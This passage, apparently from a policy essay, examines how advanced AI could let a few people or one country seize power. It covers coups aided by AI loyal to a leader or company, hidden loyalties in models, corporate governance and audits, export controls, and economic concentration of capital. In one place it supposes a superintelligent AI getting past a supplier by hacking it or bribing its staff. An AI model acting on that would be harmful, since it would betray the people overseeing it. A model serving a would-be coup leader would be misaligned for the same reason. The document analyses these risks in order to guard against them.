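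Cotra suggests requiring companies to sell any model they use internally and to train their models to obey the law rather than the company. The sales requirement would prevent a secret lead, but it would also give every customer the model's most dangerous abilities. Forethought would share general reasoning and strategic skills widely while keeping weapons development under close government oversight. Cotra points out that keeping several companies level also tightens the race between them, which leaves each less time to make its AI safe.

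A powerful leader could abolish many of these safeguards while preparing a coup. Forethought answers that neither side of a contract can change its terms alone, and that many people who might seize power are opportunists who would never try if it were difficult. It adds that nobody knows who will be in a position to stage a coup, so even powerful people have a reason to support protections now. That reason will weaken once it becomes clear who is ahead.

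### Anthropic's ownership structure

Anthropic's stock-market filing of 26 October 2026 shows how one leading company divides control. According to Fortune's report on the filing, public shareholders get almost no control. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are barred from directly owning Anthropic's stock, elects a majority of the board. On almost everything else, the seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the vote through a single share owned by their joint company. They lose that vote once the joint company has had fewer than three of them in it for 90 days.

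This arrangement makes it harder for outside investors to take over and means that most directors do not owe their seats to the founders. But it leaves the important decisions to a small number of people and does not determine whom the AI obeys.

In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Nearly all of the staff threatened to leave, and he was back in charge within five days. The board had the legal power to remove him but couldn't run the company without its employees. If AI did most of the employees' work, whoever the AI obeyed would win such a dispute. A trust that elects the board protects the public only if the board also controls the company's AI and computers, and outsiders would need audits to know whether it does.

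### Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War

A 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War was a harder test of contract terms. Anthropic supplied its AI, Claude, to the department under terms that prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives a timeline based on a later court opinion. In January, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept, and it refused. On 3 March he formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and three days later the department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

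Anthropic sued and won the first ruling. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, found that the department had illegally punished the company (Fortune, 2026, *Judge: Pentagon punished Anthropic for ‘arrogance,’ and that’s illegal*; Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Under the ruling, the department could still choose another supplier, but it could not tell other agencies and its contractors to cut unrelated ties with Anthropic (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

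Anthropic lost a separate, narrower case. On 25 September a divided appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion of Claude from the department's own supply chain (Law360, *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*). The majority relied on a 2018 law about the security of government purchases. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* warns that the decision may make other contractors more careful about disagreeing with the department in public.

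The case supports nonplus's view that a government is much stronger than an AI company today. It also shows the limits of Forethought's hope for contracts, because the government could not rewrite Anthropic's terms but could stop buying from the company. Restrictions like Anthropic's therefore protect against a dangerous leader only if every capable supplier insists on them or a law imposes them on the government.

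There is also a serious argument for the department's position. If a company can decide what an army's AI will refuse to do, it has power over the army that no voter gave it. Cotra similarly fears that AI loyal to a company's values would leave the government working through what amount to foreign double agents. A law passed by an elected legislature would avoid this problem, but the phrase "any lawful use" does not, because some steps towards a coup break no law and a government's own lawyers usually decide first what is lawful.

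### The White House commitment

On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and the leaders of several technology companies signed an agreement at the White House. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* identifies it as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities and the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The standards are voluntary, according to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*.

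Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies promised strong internal controls, an independent outside auditor to check them, and a board committee at each company to review the results. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and said about ten people would form a committee to oversee the whole effort. According to the text, it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

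Forethought recommends outside auditors as one safeguard, so the agreement could be a useful start. How well it protects against hidden loyalties would depend on whether the auditors can examine training data and code, and on what happens when they find a problem. Görgen (2026), in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, objects that no public authority receives the audit reports or can punish a company. An auditor who suspected a chief executive would report to a committee of that executive's board. This is less worrying at Anthropic, where the trust elects most of the board, than at a company whose chief executive controls the votes.

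The four steps also apply only to the companies. None of them limits what a president may ask a company's AI to do, or requires the company to tell Congress about such a request. By nonplus's estimates, cooperation between a head of government and a leading AI company is one of the two most likely routes to rule by a few, and the agreement would do little to prevent it.

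## One country that outgrows the rest of the world

A country might come to dominate the others without a war or a coup, by growing its economy until theirs were tiny in comparison. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, examines whether this is economically possible, leaving military force aside. If it is, the leading country might gain a decisive strategic advantage without breaking any international norms.

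### How a lead widens

In recent history, economies have grown roughly exponentially, doubling about every thirty years. Under exponential growth a lead stays constant in proportion.

Davidson expects growth to become superexponential once machines can do physical as well as intellectual work. A rich country today can buy more machines, but it can't buy more people to run them. With AGI and good robots it could turn output into workers, who would produce more output, which would pay for more workers. He illustrates the result with this equation:

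*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *k* · *Y*₀ · *t*)

*Y*₀ is a country's starting output, *t* is time, and *k* sets the overall speed. Under the equation, a country's percentage growth rate is proportional to its output, so an economy eight times as large has eight times the growth rate. Suppose a large country starts with an output of 8 and a small one with 1, *k* is 0.01, and *t* is in years.

| Year | Large country | Small country | Ratio |
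|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| 6 | 15.4 | 1.06 | 14.5 |
| 10 | 40 | 1.11 | 36 |
| 12 | 200 | 1.14 | 176 |

Half a year later the equation gives the large country infinite output, so it can only describe growth until something runs out.

The argument doesn't depend on this exact equation. Suppose two countries follow the same growth path, and one has an economy 50% larger. At 3% growth, it is about 14 years ahead. If growth later speeds up until economies double every two years, that 14-year lead amounts to seven doublings, and the leader's economy is 128 times the follower's. Davidson thinks output could eventually double in weeks.

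Growth may never accelerate like this, and Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed it up much. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) found that growth in world output had accelerated greatly over 10,000 years, but that income per person in the leading economies had grown steadily for the last 150. A likely reason is that greater wealth stopped leading to larger populations. Open Philanthropy explains that new ideas about growing wheat or raising sheep used to increase the population, but in the last century or so women in most countries have had fewer children as living standards rose. Robots could restore the old feedback if greater wealth again produced more workers. *The limits to explosive growth*, a sceptical review from the Foundation for American Innovation, considers Davidson's report useful as a thought experiment but limited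 in its methods.

The lead would widen a great deal even if economies didn't double every few weeks. Economists usually use "explosive" growth to mean 30% a year or more. At 30%, a 14-year lead would make the leader's economy about 39 times the size of the follower's.

### Why the leader needs half the world

The equation treats each country as a sealed economy that grows only from its own output. Countries that trade share in each other's growth, so trading blocs are a better comparison. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If all other countries traded with one another but not with the United States, they would form the larger economy and outgrow it. With starting outputs of 1 and 3 and the same *k*, the American share would fall from 25% to under 5% in thirty years.

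A leader with more than half of world output is in a much stronger position. If it starts with an output of 6 and the rest of the world starts with 4, its share rises from 60% to 86% in fifteen years, even if the other countries trade freely among themselves.

Davidson thinks America could come to produce more than half of world output, based on the industrial revolution. Britain's share of world output rose from 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900. America's share can't rise eightfold from 25%, so he instead multiplies the ratio of America's output to the rest of the world's by eight. That ratio is now 1 to 3 and would become 8 to 3, giving America about 70% of world output. The same method gives China, which starts at 1 to 4, about two-thirds.

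Britain is a single historical case, and not a very close parallel. Its rise took four centuries, and it started so small that the rest of the world could easily supply its cotton and buy its cloth. An economy that already produces a quarter of the world's output would find it harder to outpace its own customers. The result also depends on how one measures output. Adjusted for local prices, America's share is only about 15%, and the same method would raise it to just under 60%. Britain's share has since fallen to about 3%, largely because other countries learned to do what it had done.

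A group of allies could reach half sooner than one country could. The footnotes to the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* give rough shares for the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia, which add up to 50.5%. The group would lose its majority if even Australia stayed out.

### Dependence on foreign suppliers

No country makes everything it needs. Chip production alone involves many countries. To make advanced chips without foreign help, Americans would have to rediscover what ASML has learned about printing them.

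Davidson replies that a leader might accept a temporary loss. In his example, the United States produces more than half of world output when it suddenly stops trading, and every country's output falls to a third of its previous level. The United States would still produce more than half of world output. If its economy doubled every year, it would make up the loss in about nineteen months, and if it doubled every week, in about eleven days. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, or use the threat of withdrawing to negotiate a deal that kept trade going and preserved its lead.

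The weak point is the assumption that both sides lose equally. Suppose the United States has 60 units of output and the rest of the world has 40. If American output falls by two-thirds and the rest of the world's falls by half, both end up with 20 and the American lead is gone. The side that depends more on the other's products will lose more, and that isn't obviously the rest of the world. The United States relies on Taiwan for chips, the Netherlands for chipmaking machines and China for refined rare earths.

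### Copying the leader

Davidson takes technological diffusion, the spread of inventions from their makers to others, much more seriously. In the twentieth century, Japan and China grew much faster than the United States by adopting technology that already existed. Economists call this catch-up growth, and it happens because followers can copy what the leader has to invent.

AI has been easy to copy so far. In 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and published a graph showing that it did better the longer it reasoned. Davidson thinks the announcement alone made similar systems much easier to build. DeepSeek released one, R1, about four months later. A company that sells access to its model also gives rivals answers they can train their own models on. Physical products can be copied too, since a government can hardly stop foreigners from buying a single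 robot and taking it apart.

A country that wanted to block all this would have to stop its own companies from making profitable sales. It would be poorer for a while but have a larger share of the world economy later. No company would give up these sales on its own, because it keeps all the profit from a sale and bears only a small part of the harm that a better-informed rival does to the country.

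Selling abroad would also be unusually profitable. An AI company in this period would have plenty of intelligence to sell but few factories, and most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. In Davidson's example, American AI tells German workers how to use German machines to build robots. Because the robots are in Germany, the government can tax them and local engineers can study them. If several American companies compete to sell the AI, German firms might keep most of the gains. A single American company could charge much more and instruct its AI not to help anyone copy American products.

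### The fear of being next

The members of a winning bloc would also have to trust each other. Davidson imagines 100 people who each control an equal share of the world's output. Any 51 of them could trade only among themselves and outgrow the other 49. But then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresee this might prefer that nobody form a bloc at all.

Davidson replies that some people would take the risk, as coup plotters do, that AI might make binding promises possible, and that a shared ideology such as democracy could hold a bloc together. He adds that a single country has less to fear because its government can stop half the economy from breaking away.

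He finds the points about ideology and government the most convincing, but they apply to different cases. A single country has a government to hold it together but produces less than half of world output. The bloc that produces half has no common government, and its members already quarrel about trade.

Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a deliberate and well-coordinated effort to block diffusion. He thinks the most likely version is an American-led bloc that extends today's controls on AI chips in order to outgrow authoritarian countries. Rulers who had taken power in a coup might also try it. He doubts that a democratic United States would do this to other democracies, because it would make Americans temporarily poorer and go against many of their values.

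### Whether a few months would be enough

Some people think a short head start would give a decisive advantage without any national effort. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues from military history. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and later generations of ships and aircraft became obsolete almost as fast, so a great power thirty years ahead of all the others could probably have conquered the world. If progress became 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of four months to three years might give the same advantage.

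Kokotajlo also argued that leaks and spying would not speed up to match, because people would still be doing them. The Soviet Union had spies inside the American atomic bomb project and still needed four more years to build its own bomb. Britain passed laws to keep its early industrial machinery at home, but entrepreneurs and spies carried the designs abroad. Kokotajlo thought one AI company could keep secrets much better than a whole economy.

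A few months later, he explained a mistake in his argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. A company that knows 90 things its rivals don't is three years ahead if they discover 30 things a year, but less than four months ahead once they discover 300 a year. A lead in time therefore shrinks as progress speeds up, unless the leader makes a large part of the progress itself and keeps it secret.

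Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, returned to the question in the comments on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*. By then he assumed that most progress would happen inside one AI project. He argued that if that project advanced at 100 times the normal speed, foreign engineers would still take months to dissect and copy a new product, which would be obsolete by the time they finished. He thought even a country as small as Israel might outgrow the world if it had superintelligence six months before anyone else and nobody attacked or blockaded it.

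Davidson answered that AI would speed up copying as much as inventing, since the copier starts with more clues. That is true only if the followers have good AI too. Davidson expects they will, because companies will want to sell it to them and rivals will eventually build their own. Kokotajlo expects the leader to keep its best AI for itself, sell something worse, and find ways to slow its rivals down. Davidson conceded that in a very fast takeoff, Chinese AI that was six months behind might well not be enough to help Germany catch up. He added that Germany could still catch up later if AI stopped improving so fast while robots and factories had years of growth ahead.

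The speed of building therefore matters as much as the length of the lead. A country with a quarter of the world's factories and machines must triple them to match everybody else's, which takes about 1.6 doublings. Davidson guesses that physical capital would double in about a year soon after AGI, so tripling it would take nineteen months. It would take four years if automated factories double every two and a half years, the figure MacAskill and Moorhouse give. A six-month lead is enough only if factories double in less than four months, and that assumes nobody else builds anything in the meantime. Nobody has shown that mines, power stations and factories can grow this fast, though Kokotajlo may be right about software.

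Outgrowing the rest of the world would be harder for a single company than for a country. Davidson puts the world's physical capital at about $400 trillion. A company that started with $1 trillion would need nine doublings to pass that, which would take nine months at one doubling a month. It would also need help from firms like ASML, which could reject a bad offer and wait for the runner-up to build equally good AI. Kokotajlo thinks a superintelligent AI could get round ASML by hacking it, bribing its staff or buying from its suppliers. Davidson replied that ASML keeps much of what it knows on offline computers and in people's heads. He still thinks a single company is unlikely to succeed, though the exchange made him think it more plausible.

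### What being outgrown would mean

Even a country with 99% of world output might not control the remaining 1%. Sam Winter-Levy objected to Davidson that nuclear weapons would still protect much poorer countries, as Fearon argues about North Korea. Davidson admitted that he should have addressed this, but replied that an economic lead that large would also bring a technological lead, which would probably make it possible to disarm other countries eventually.

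People in the rest of the world would not necessarily become poor. If world output rose a thousandfold and the United States produced 99% of it, the other countries would still produce ten times as much as the whole world does now, or about thirteen times their own present output. This would still be a capture, because about 4% of humanity would hold nearly all the economic power and everyone else would depend on their goodwill.

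### Sunlight and territory in space

Catch-up growth should eventually erode any lead that rests on better technology, because technology can't improve forever and other countries will reach the same limit later. Davidson's other route, which MacAskill and Moorhouse also describe, doesn't require a lasting technological lead, because a country could use a temporary one to take resources that nobody owns yet, mostly in space.

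Space is attractive because nearly all of the Sun's light misses the Earth. Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts of power, and sunlight reaches the Earth at about 170,000 trillion watts, over 8,000 times as much. At present rates of growth, humanity won't need all of that sunlight soon, but an economy whose energy use doubled every year would need it within about thirteen years.

If each country took resources in space in proportion to its output, a country's lead could become permanent, though it wouldn't widen. For example, if the United States reached 90% of world output through better technology but never left the Earth, its share would fall again as other countries caught up. But if it took 90% of the solar system's energy and raw materials while it was ahead, it could stay near 90% indefinitely.

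Davidson leaves open whether the first country to reach space could take more than its share. Suppose factories in space build more factories, and every country's factories double at the same rate until they run out of room. A country that starts one doubling late ends up with half as many factories as the leader. It would have to start more than six and a half doublings late to end up with only 1% of the total. That is nearly seven years if factories double every year, but about seven months if they double every month.

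A leader that controlled the space near Earth might also block its rivals' launches, because rockets are easy to see and vulnerable on the way up. But shooting down a nuclear power's rockets could start a war, and rivals can shoot back. The United States, Russia, China and India have each destroyed one of their own satellites in a test. Peaceful dominance is easier to achieve. SpaceX operates well over half of all working satellites because its reusable rockets made launches much cheaper, though this hasn't kept other companies or the Chinese government out of orbit.

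International law forbids countries to own territory in space but does much less to stop them using it. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which all the main spacefaring countries have joined, space is free for everyone to explore and use. The Moon and other bodies are "not subject to national appropriation", whether by a claim of sovereignty or by occupation. The treaty also prohibits nuclear weapons in orbit and military bases on the Moon. It doesn't mention mining. A 2015 American law lets citizens own what they extract, and Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have passed similar laws. Some lawyers object that a company that removes all the metal from an asteroid has in effect appropriated the asteroid.

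Solar collectors raise the same problem on a larger scale. A country that put billions of them around the Sun would claim no territory, but it might leave little light for anyone else. The treaty requires countries to consult each other before doing anything that could harmfully interfere with others' activities, but it creates no court to settle disputes. Any member can also leave with a year's notice, and if factories doubled every month, they would multiply about 4,000-fold in that year.

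### Export controls in practice

Davidson's conclusion depends on whether governments will seriously try to block diffusion. The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips since 2022. *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (Chan, 2026) reports that American-led controls also keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the chip controls have helped keep Anthropic and OpenAI in the lead, but Chinese companies are finding workarounds and narrowing the gap.

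The best Chinese models are some months behind the best American ones. Many of the Chinese models are open-weight, so countries with no leading AI company can download them and run them on their own computers. AI therefore still spreads quickly, even under the chip controls. The gap may be larger than published models show, since the leading companies have stronger ones that they haven't released. But it is still far smaller than Kokotajlo's argument requires. At METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed, a six-month lead is worth about a year of ordinary progress, while Kokotajlo was thinking of thirty years of it.

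In June 2026 the American government briefly extended its export controls from chips to AI models. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner, including its own employees, access to its Fable and Mythos models (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). Anthropic responded by switching off both models for everyone (Kahn, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, 2026). Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes this use of export law as unprecedented and legally doubtful. The department withdrew the order on 30 June (Digital Policy Alert, *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*, 2026).

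The order lasted eighteen days. A government can cut off foreigners quickly, but this attempt cut off American customers as well. Davidson's scenario would require controls that lasted for years and covered every leading company and many of the products their AI helped to invent.

China may be moving in the same direction. On 16 October, its Ministry of Commerce proposed in *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026) to add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to its list of banned and restricted exports. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register before they sell these technologies abroad or license them for use there. Chan reports that the restrictions could cover models with 2 trillion or more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). At least two Chinese models, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max, already exceed that size.

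However, the exceptions are large. According to Xie and Huang (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, the ministry explained that a company would need permission to install a restricted model on computers abroad but not to sell access to it through an app or website. Companies that wanted to release AI technology openly would get a licence almost automatically, and anything already public would be exempt. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that within a week of the announcement, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas.

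A government determined to outgrow the rest of the world would be unlikely to let its companies give away their best models, but the draft would make it easier to tighten the rules later. Reuters reported in July, according to AsiaOne, that Chinese officials had discussed with large technology companies restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones.

The draft's twelve solar technologies may matter as much as the AI. According to Xie and Huang, companies would need licences to export, install or upgrade solar production lines that use the restricted technologies. These controls could slow other countries in building the factories and power supplies that fast growth would need. China already makes nearly 30% of the world's manufactured goods, compared with about 17% for the United States. If China caught up in AI before robots began building factories,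 it would enter that phase with a larger industrial base than the United States.

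## Owners of capital who no longer need workers

A minority could also capture the transition through ordinary wages, profits and inheritance, without a coup or a government trying to hold other countries back. Most people live by selling their work. If machines could do all of it more cheaply, nearly all income would go to the machines' owners, and most people own very little. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel predict that without heavy redistribution, almost everything would eventually belong to the people who were richest when full automation arrived, or to their heirs.

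### Why machines have raised wages so far

Their title refers to *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), in which the French economist Thomas Piketty argued that the rich pull steadily further ahead because they save more and earn higher returns, until a war or some other shock destroys their fortunes. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future.

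Capital means the machines, buildings and other assets that people use to produce things. A carpenter gains a lot from a first hammer but little from a third. So as the rich accumulate capital, each new piece of it earns less, while employers compete harder for people to use it and wages rise. Trammell and Patel compare the rich to a few families who own every well in a desert. If they all keep digging until the desert is a swamp, they have far more water to sell, but the price falls so much that they earn less in total, and the benefit goes to everyone who drinks the water.

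There is good evidence that capital has so far complemented workers rather than replaced them. Among the most advanced economies, those with more capital per worker tend to pay a smaller share of income to the owners of capital. Inventors have also concentrated on getting more out of each worker. A business with a hundred workers and a thousand robots that did the same job would gain ten times as much from making the robots 1% better as from making the workers 1% better. So if machines had been able to replace people, inventors would have worked mainly on improving machines.

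Full automation would change this because robots could use the hammers. A new robot would not need a worker to be useful, so building more robots would not make workers scarcer or raise their pay.

### The elasticity of substitution

How much workers gain from new capital depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily employers replace workers with capital. In an example from Albrecht's *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the elasticity is 2 if firms use 20% more equipment per worker when wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of equipment. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour in the United States. Most estimates are well below 1.

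Economists often work with a production function in which this elasticity is constant, known as a CES function:

*Y* = [*aK*^ρ + (1 − *a*)*L*^ρ]^(1/ρ)

*Y* is output, *K* is capital, *L* is labour, and *a* sets capital's starting share. The elasticity is 1/(1 − ρ). If each unit of capital or labour earns what one more unit would add to output, the ratio of capital's income to labour's is (*a*/(1 − *a*)) × (*K*/*L*)^ρ.

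Suppose capital starts with a third of all income, so *a* is 1/3, and capital per worker then grows 100-fold.

| Elasticity | ρ | Output | Wages | Capital's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.5 times | 2.2 times | 0.5% |
| 1 | 0 | 4.6 times | 4.6 times | 33% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 16 times | 4 times | 83% |
| Unlimited | 1 | 34 times | unchanged | 98% |

If the owners have a hundred times as much capital, they receive five-sixths of all income when the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is 2, but almost none when it is 0.5.

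When the elasticity is 2, wages still quadruple while the owners' income rises fortyfold, so workers' pay can rise even as their share of income falls. If machines replace people perfectly, the owners' income rises a hundredfold and wages don't rise at all. The table leaves out improvements in the machines themselves, which could push wages down, perhaps eventually below what a person needs to live on.

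### Who would own the machines

Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital, and everyone held the same mix of assets, income would become as unequal as wealth. The highest income Gini recorded for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

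But people don't all hold the same mix of assets. About half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans is in property, mostly their own homes, and an ordinary house in Kansas City doesn't help make robots. Company shares would gain much more, and their ownership is far more concentrated. The richest 1% of American households own 54% of publicly traded shares held by households, while the poorer half own 1%. An average household in the top 1% has about 2,700 times as much in shares as an average household in the bottom half.

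Small differences in saving would then matter more than they do now. Suppose two families have equal fortunes, and one reinvests all its income from capital while the other spends a quarter of it. If capital earns 5% a year, the thriftier family is 1.8 times as rich as the other after fifty years. If capital earns 20%, it is 8.4 times as rich. Trammell and Patel expect rich families to save more and also to earn higher returns, because they can buy into private companies that small investors can't. The share of American corporate capital in private companies has already risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%.

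New fortunes have always disturbed this pattern, since a clever founder with no money can still overtake an heir. That would stop if the best entrepreneurs were AI systems owned by people who were already rich. An heir who wasted a fortune could never earn it back either. Poor countries would face a similar problem, because they have mostly caught up by combining cheap labour with imported machines. Trammell and Patel think that only a steep worldwide tax on capital could keep inequality within limits.

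### Whether people would still have paid work

Albrecht accepts that AI could raise capital's share a great deal but doubts it would reach 100%. He argues that unless machines replace people perfectly, labour's share can approach zero only if capital grows without limit. Investors will add machines only while each new one earns enough to cover its loss of value and reward them for waiting. An AI chip can lose 30% of its value in a year, largely because a better one comes out. If investors also want 3% for waiting, a new chip has to earn 33% a year.

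As an invented example, suppose the elasticity is 2, machines earn 60% a year at first, and investors require at least 33%. The return falls towards 20% as capital accumulates, so investors stop adding machines when it reaches 33%, by which point capital per worker has grown about 9.5-fold. Capital's share settles at about 61%, and wages are about 70% higher than at the start. If investors required only 15%, they would never stop, and labour's share would dwindle towards nothing.

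The result therefore depends on how fast machines lose their value. Albrecht points out that rapid progress makes machines good at replacing people but also makes last year's machines obsolete. This point is fair for the next few decades but weaker for the 22nd century. If technology eventually stops improving, machines will become obsolete much more slowly, and investors will accept lower returns.

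Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, is less patient with this analysis and asks why anyone would study how easily capital replaces labour in a world where it has already done so. He and Albrecht are mostly describing different periods. Albrecht says we would have to live through a long period in which labour still mattered, while Mowshowitz is interested in what comes after.

Ben Thompson, a technology analyst, doubts that human work would lose its value. In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, he notes that 81% of Americans worked in agriculture in 1810 and about 1% did two hundred years later. Machines replaced nearly all of those workers, and people moved into much better-paid work that nobody in 1810 could have imagined. Thompson also expects people to keep wanting things from other people. He thinks human art will become more desirable once AI art is everywhere, and that listeners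 value a podcaster partly for being human.

The history of farming is less reassuring than it looks, because farm workers moved into factory and office jobs that machines couldn't yet do. Under full automation, machines could do the new jobs too. The preference for human work is the better argument. Trammell and Patel allow for it by defining automation as full if, for every job, buyers regard a machine-made alternative as close enough. So the disagreement is about how much of their income people would insist on spending on human work. If everyone, rich and poor, always spent 30% of their income on things that people make or do, labour's share of income would stay near 30% however cheap everything else became.

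That would keep many people in work, although it might not spread the money widely. Thompson's example of podcasting is odd, because one popular podcaster can serve millions of listeners. Nursing, teaching and live music would employ more people for the same spending.

Thompson also asks whether it matters who owns the robots if AI can do everything for everybody. It does, because somebody has to decide that the robots will serve people who can't pay. Mowshowitz, who isn't much troubled by inequality as such, insists on this point. Falling prices don't help a person with no income, so people without capital would depend on redistribution or charity, even if a very small tax would keep them comfortable.

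### Governments that don't need taxpayers

Whether governments would impose such a tax depends on whether they still had a reason to care what most people want. Some writers use the term "intelligence curse" for the danger that governments would lose that reason. The term is modeled on the resource curse, the supposed tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to stay poor and badly governed. A government funded by oil, or by taxes on AI companies, has less need for educated and productive citizens.

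Most rich countries still rely far more on taxing workers than on taxing company profits. In 2022, taxes on company profits supplied about 12% of tax revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. About half of revenue came from personal income taxes and social security contributions, which depend largely on people having jobs. If full automation removed those jobs, governments would have to raise most of that money from the owners of machines.

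Kulveit and colleagues think that states have served people because they needed them. They give the examples of South Korea and Taiwan, autocracies that educated their people in order to grow and became democracies about two generations later. They also expect investment in people to fall before AI takes over the work, because students won't spend seven years training for a profession that may not exist when they finish, and employers won't pay for the training.

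Redistribution would solve the shortage of money but could make the political problem worse. If the government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would depend more than ever on a government that no longer depended on them. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden, because everyone's welfare would rest on the good behaviour of the state. They distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people grow richer but lose influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet even basic needs. Under relative disempowerment the economy would look healthy by the usual measures, so few people might notice their loss of influence.

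### What oil states show

Research on the resource curse gives this argument only partial support. In 1995 the economists Jeffrey Sachs and Andrew Warner found that countries that relied heavily on exporting natural resources in 1970 had grown more slowly over the next two decades. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries with more oil wealth tended to be less democratic. But poor, undemocratic countries may depend on oil because they have failed to build other industries, in which case oil did not cause their problems.

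Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tried to settle whether oil weakens democracy in 2011 by following individual countries over time, in some cases back to 1800. They found that countries did not generally become less democratic as their oil income grew. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the harm began only around 1980, after governments had taken over their oil industries from foreign companies. If they are right, oil damages democracy when rulers receive the money. By analogy, AI profits might be most dangerous to democracy if they went directly to the government.

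A country's institutions before the money arrived also seem to matter. Norway discovered its large oil fields in 1969, when it was already a stable democracy, and it has remained one. Halvor Mehlum, Karl Moene and Ragnar Torvik found in 2006 that resources slowed growth in countries with weak institutions but not in those with strong ones. This is encouraging for today's democracies, though Norway also kept a working population that paid taxes and could go on strike.

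Even autocrats sometimes share their country's wealth. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource income per person and had also been under one ruler for decades. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that oil-rich rulers are generous when they fear revolt, and Oman's sultan came to power during a rebellion. If they are right, a ruler with a robot army would have less reason to be generous, because he would have much less reason to fear a revolt.

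### Whether voters could keep their power

Trammell and Patel think democracy could survive, and that while it lasts the change would make redistribution easier. Governments today hesitate to tax high earners heavily because they want people to work hard and start businesses. Robots wouldn't need that incentive, and voters tend to see inherited wealth as less deserved than wages. In Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, Scott Alexander similarly thinks it pretty likely that voters who tolerate billionaires today would turn against "immortal unemployed plutocrats" and tax their fortunes away.

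This assumes that votes would still count. Trammell and Patel reply that people can have power through their ability to destroy things as well as to produce them, and that technology may spread the means of destruction widely. They suggest that societies could deliberately preserve ordinary people's power, much as office workers go to the gym to replace the exercise that physical labour once provided.

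Kulveit replied in a comment on Trammell and Patel's essay that a home-made virus threatens people far more than it threatens a state that runs on machines. He added that if ordinary people could threaten the state, it would have a strong reason to watch them closely or reduce their numbers. His argument is the stronger one, and the ability to blackmail the government with biological weapons isn't a promising foundation for democracy.

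Voters have more time than the argument implies, because they will stay economically important until late in the process. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts like Kulveit's assume that progress in AI will be uninterrupted. People who are losing their jobs may interrupt it. In November 2026, Americans in ten states voted on 41 local measures about data centres, and by the next day the industry had won only one, according to *Fourteen to One* (Herbst, 2026). Laws on who owns AI and whom it obeys would be much easier to pass while governments still need people's work and taxes.

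### Whether human owners would keep control

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, thinks even the owners of capital are too confident that they will keep their power. In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, he compares them to the landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned most of the capital of their time and controlled politics, so they were well placed to profit from industry. Yet over the next one or two centuries they lost most of their power, often without a revolution.

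They lost it partly because the most valuable kind of capital changed from land to factories and railways. Most growth came from new companies, and it was hard to invest in all of them. Many began with a small loan and funded their growth from profits, so outsiders never had a chance to buy a large share. Managers also knew far more about a business than its investors did. Millidge expects all of this to happen again, but faster and with AI systems as the industrialists.

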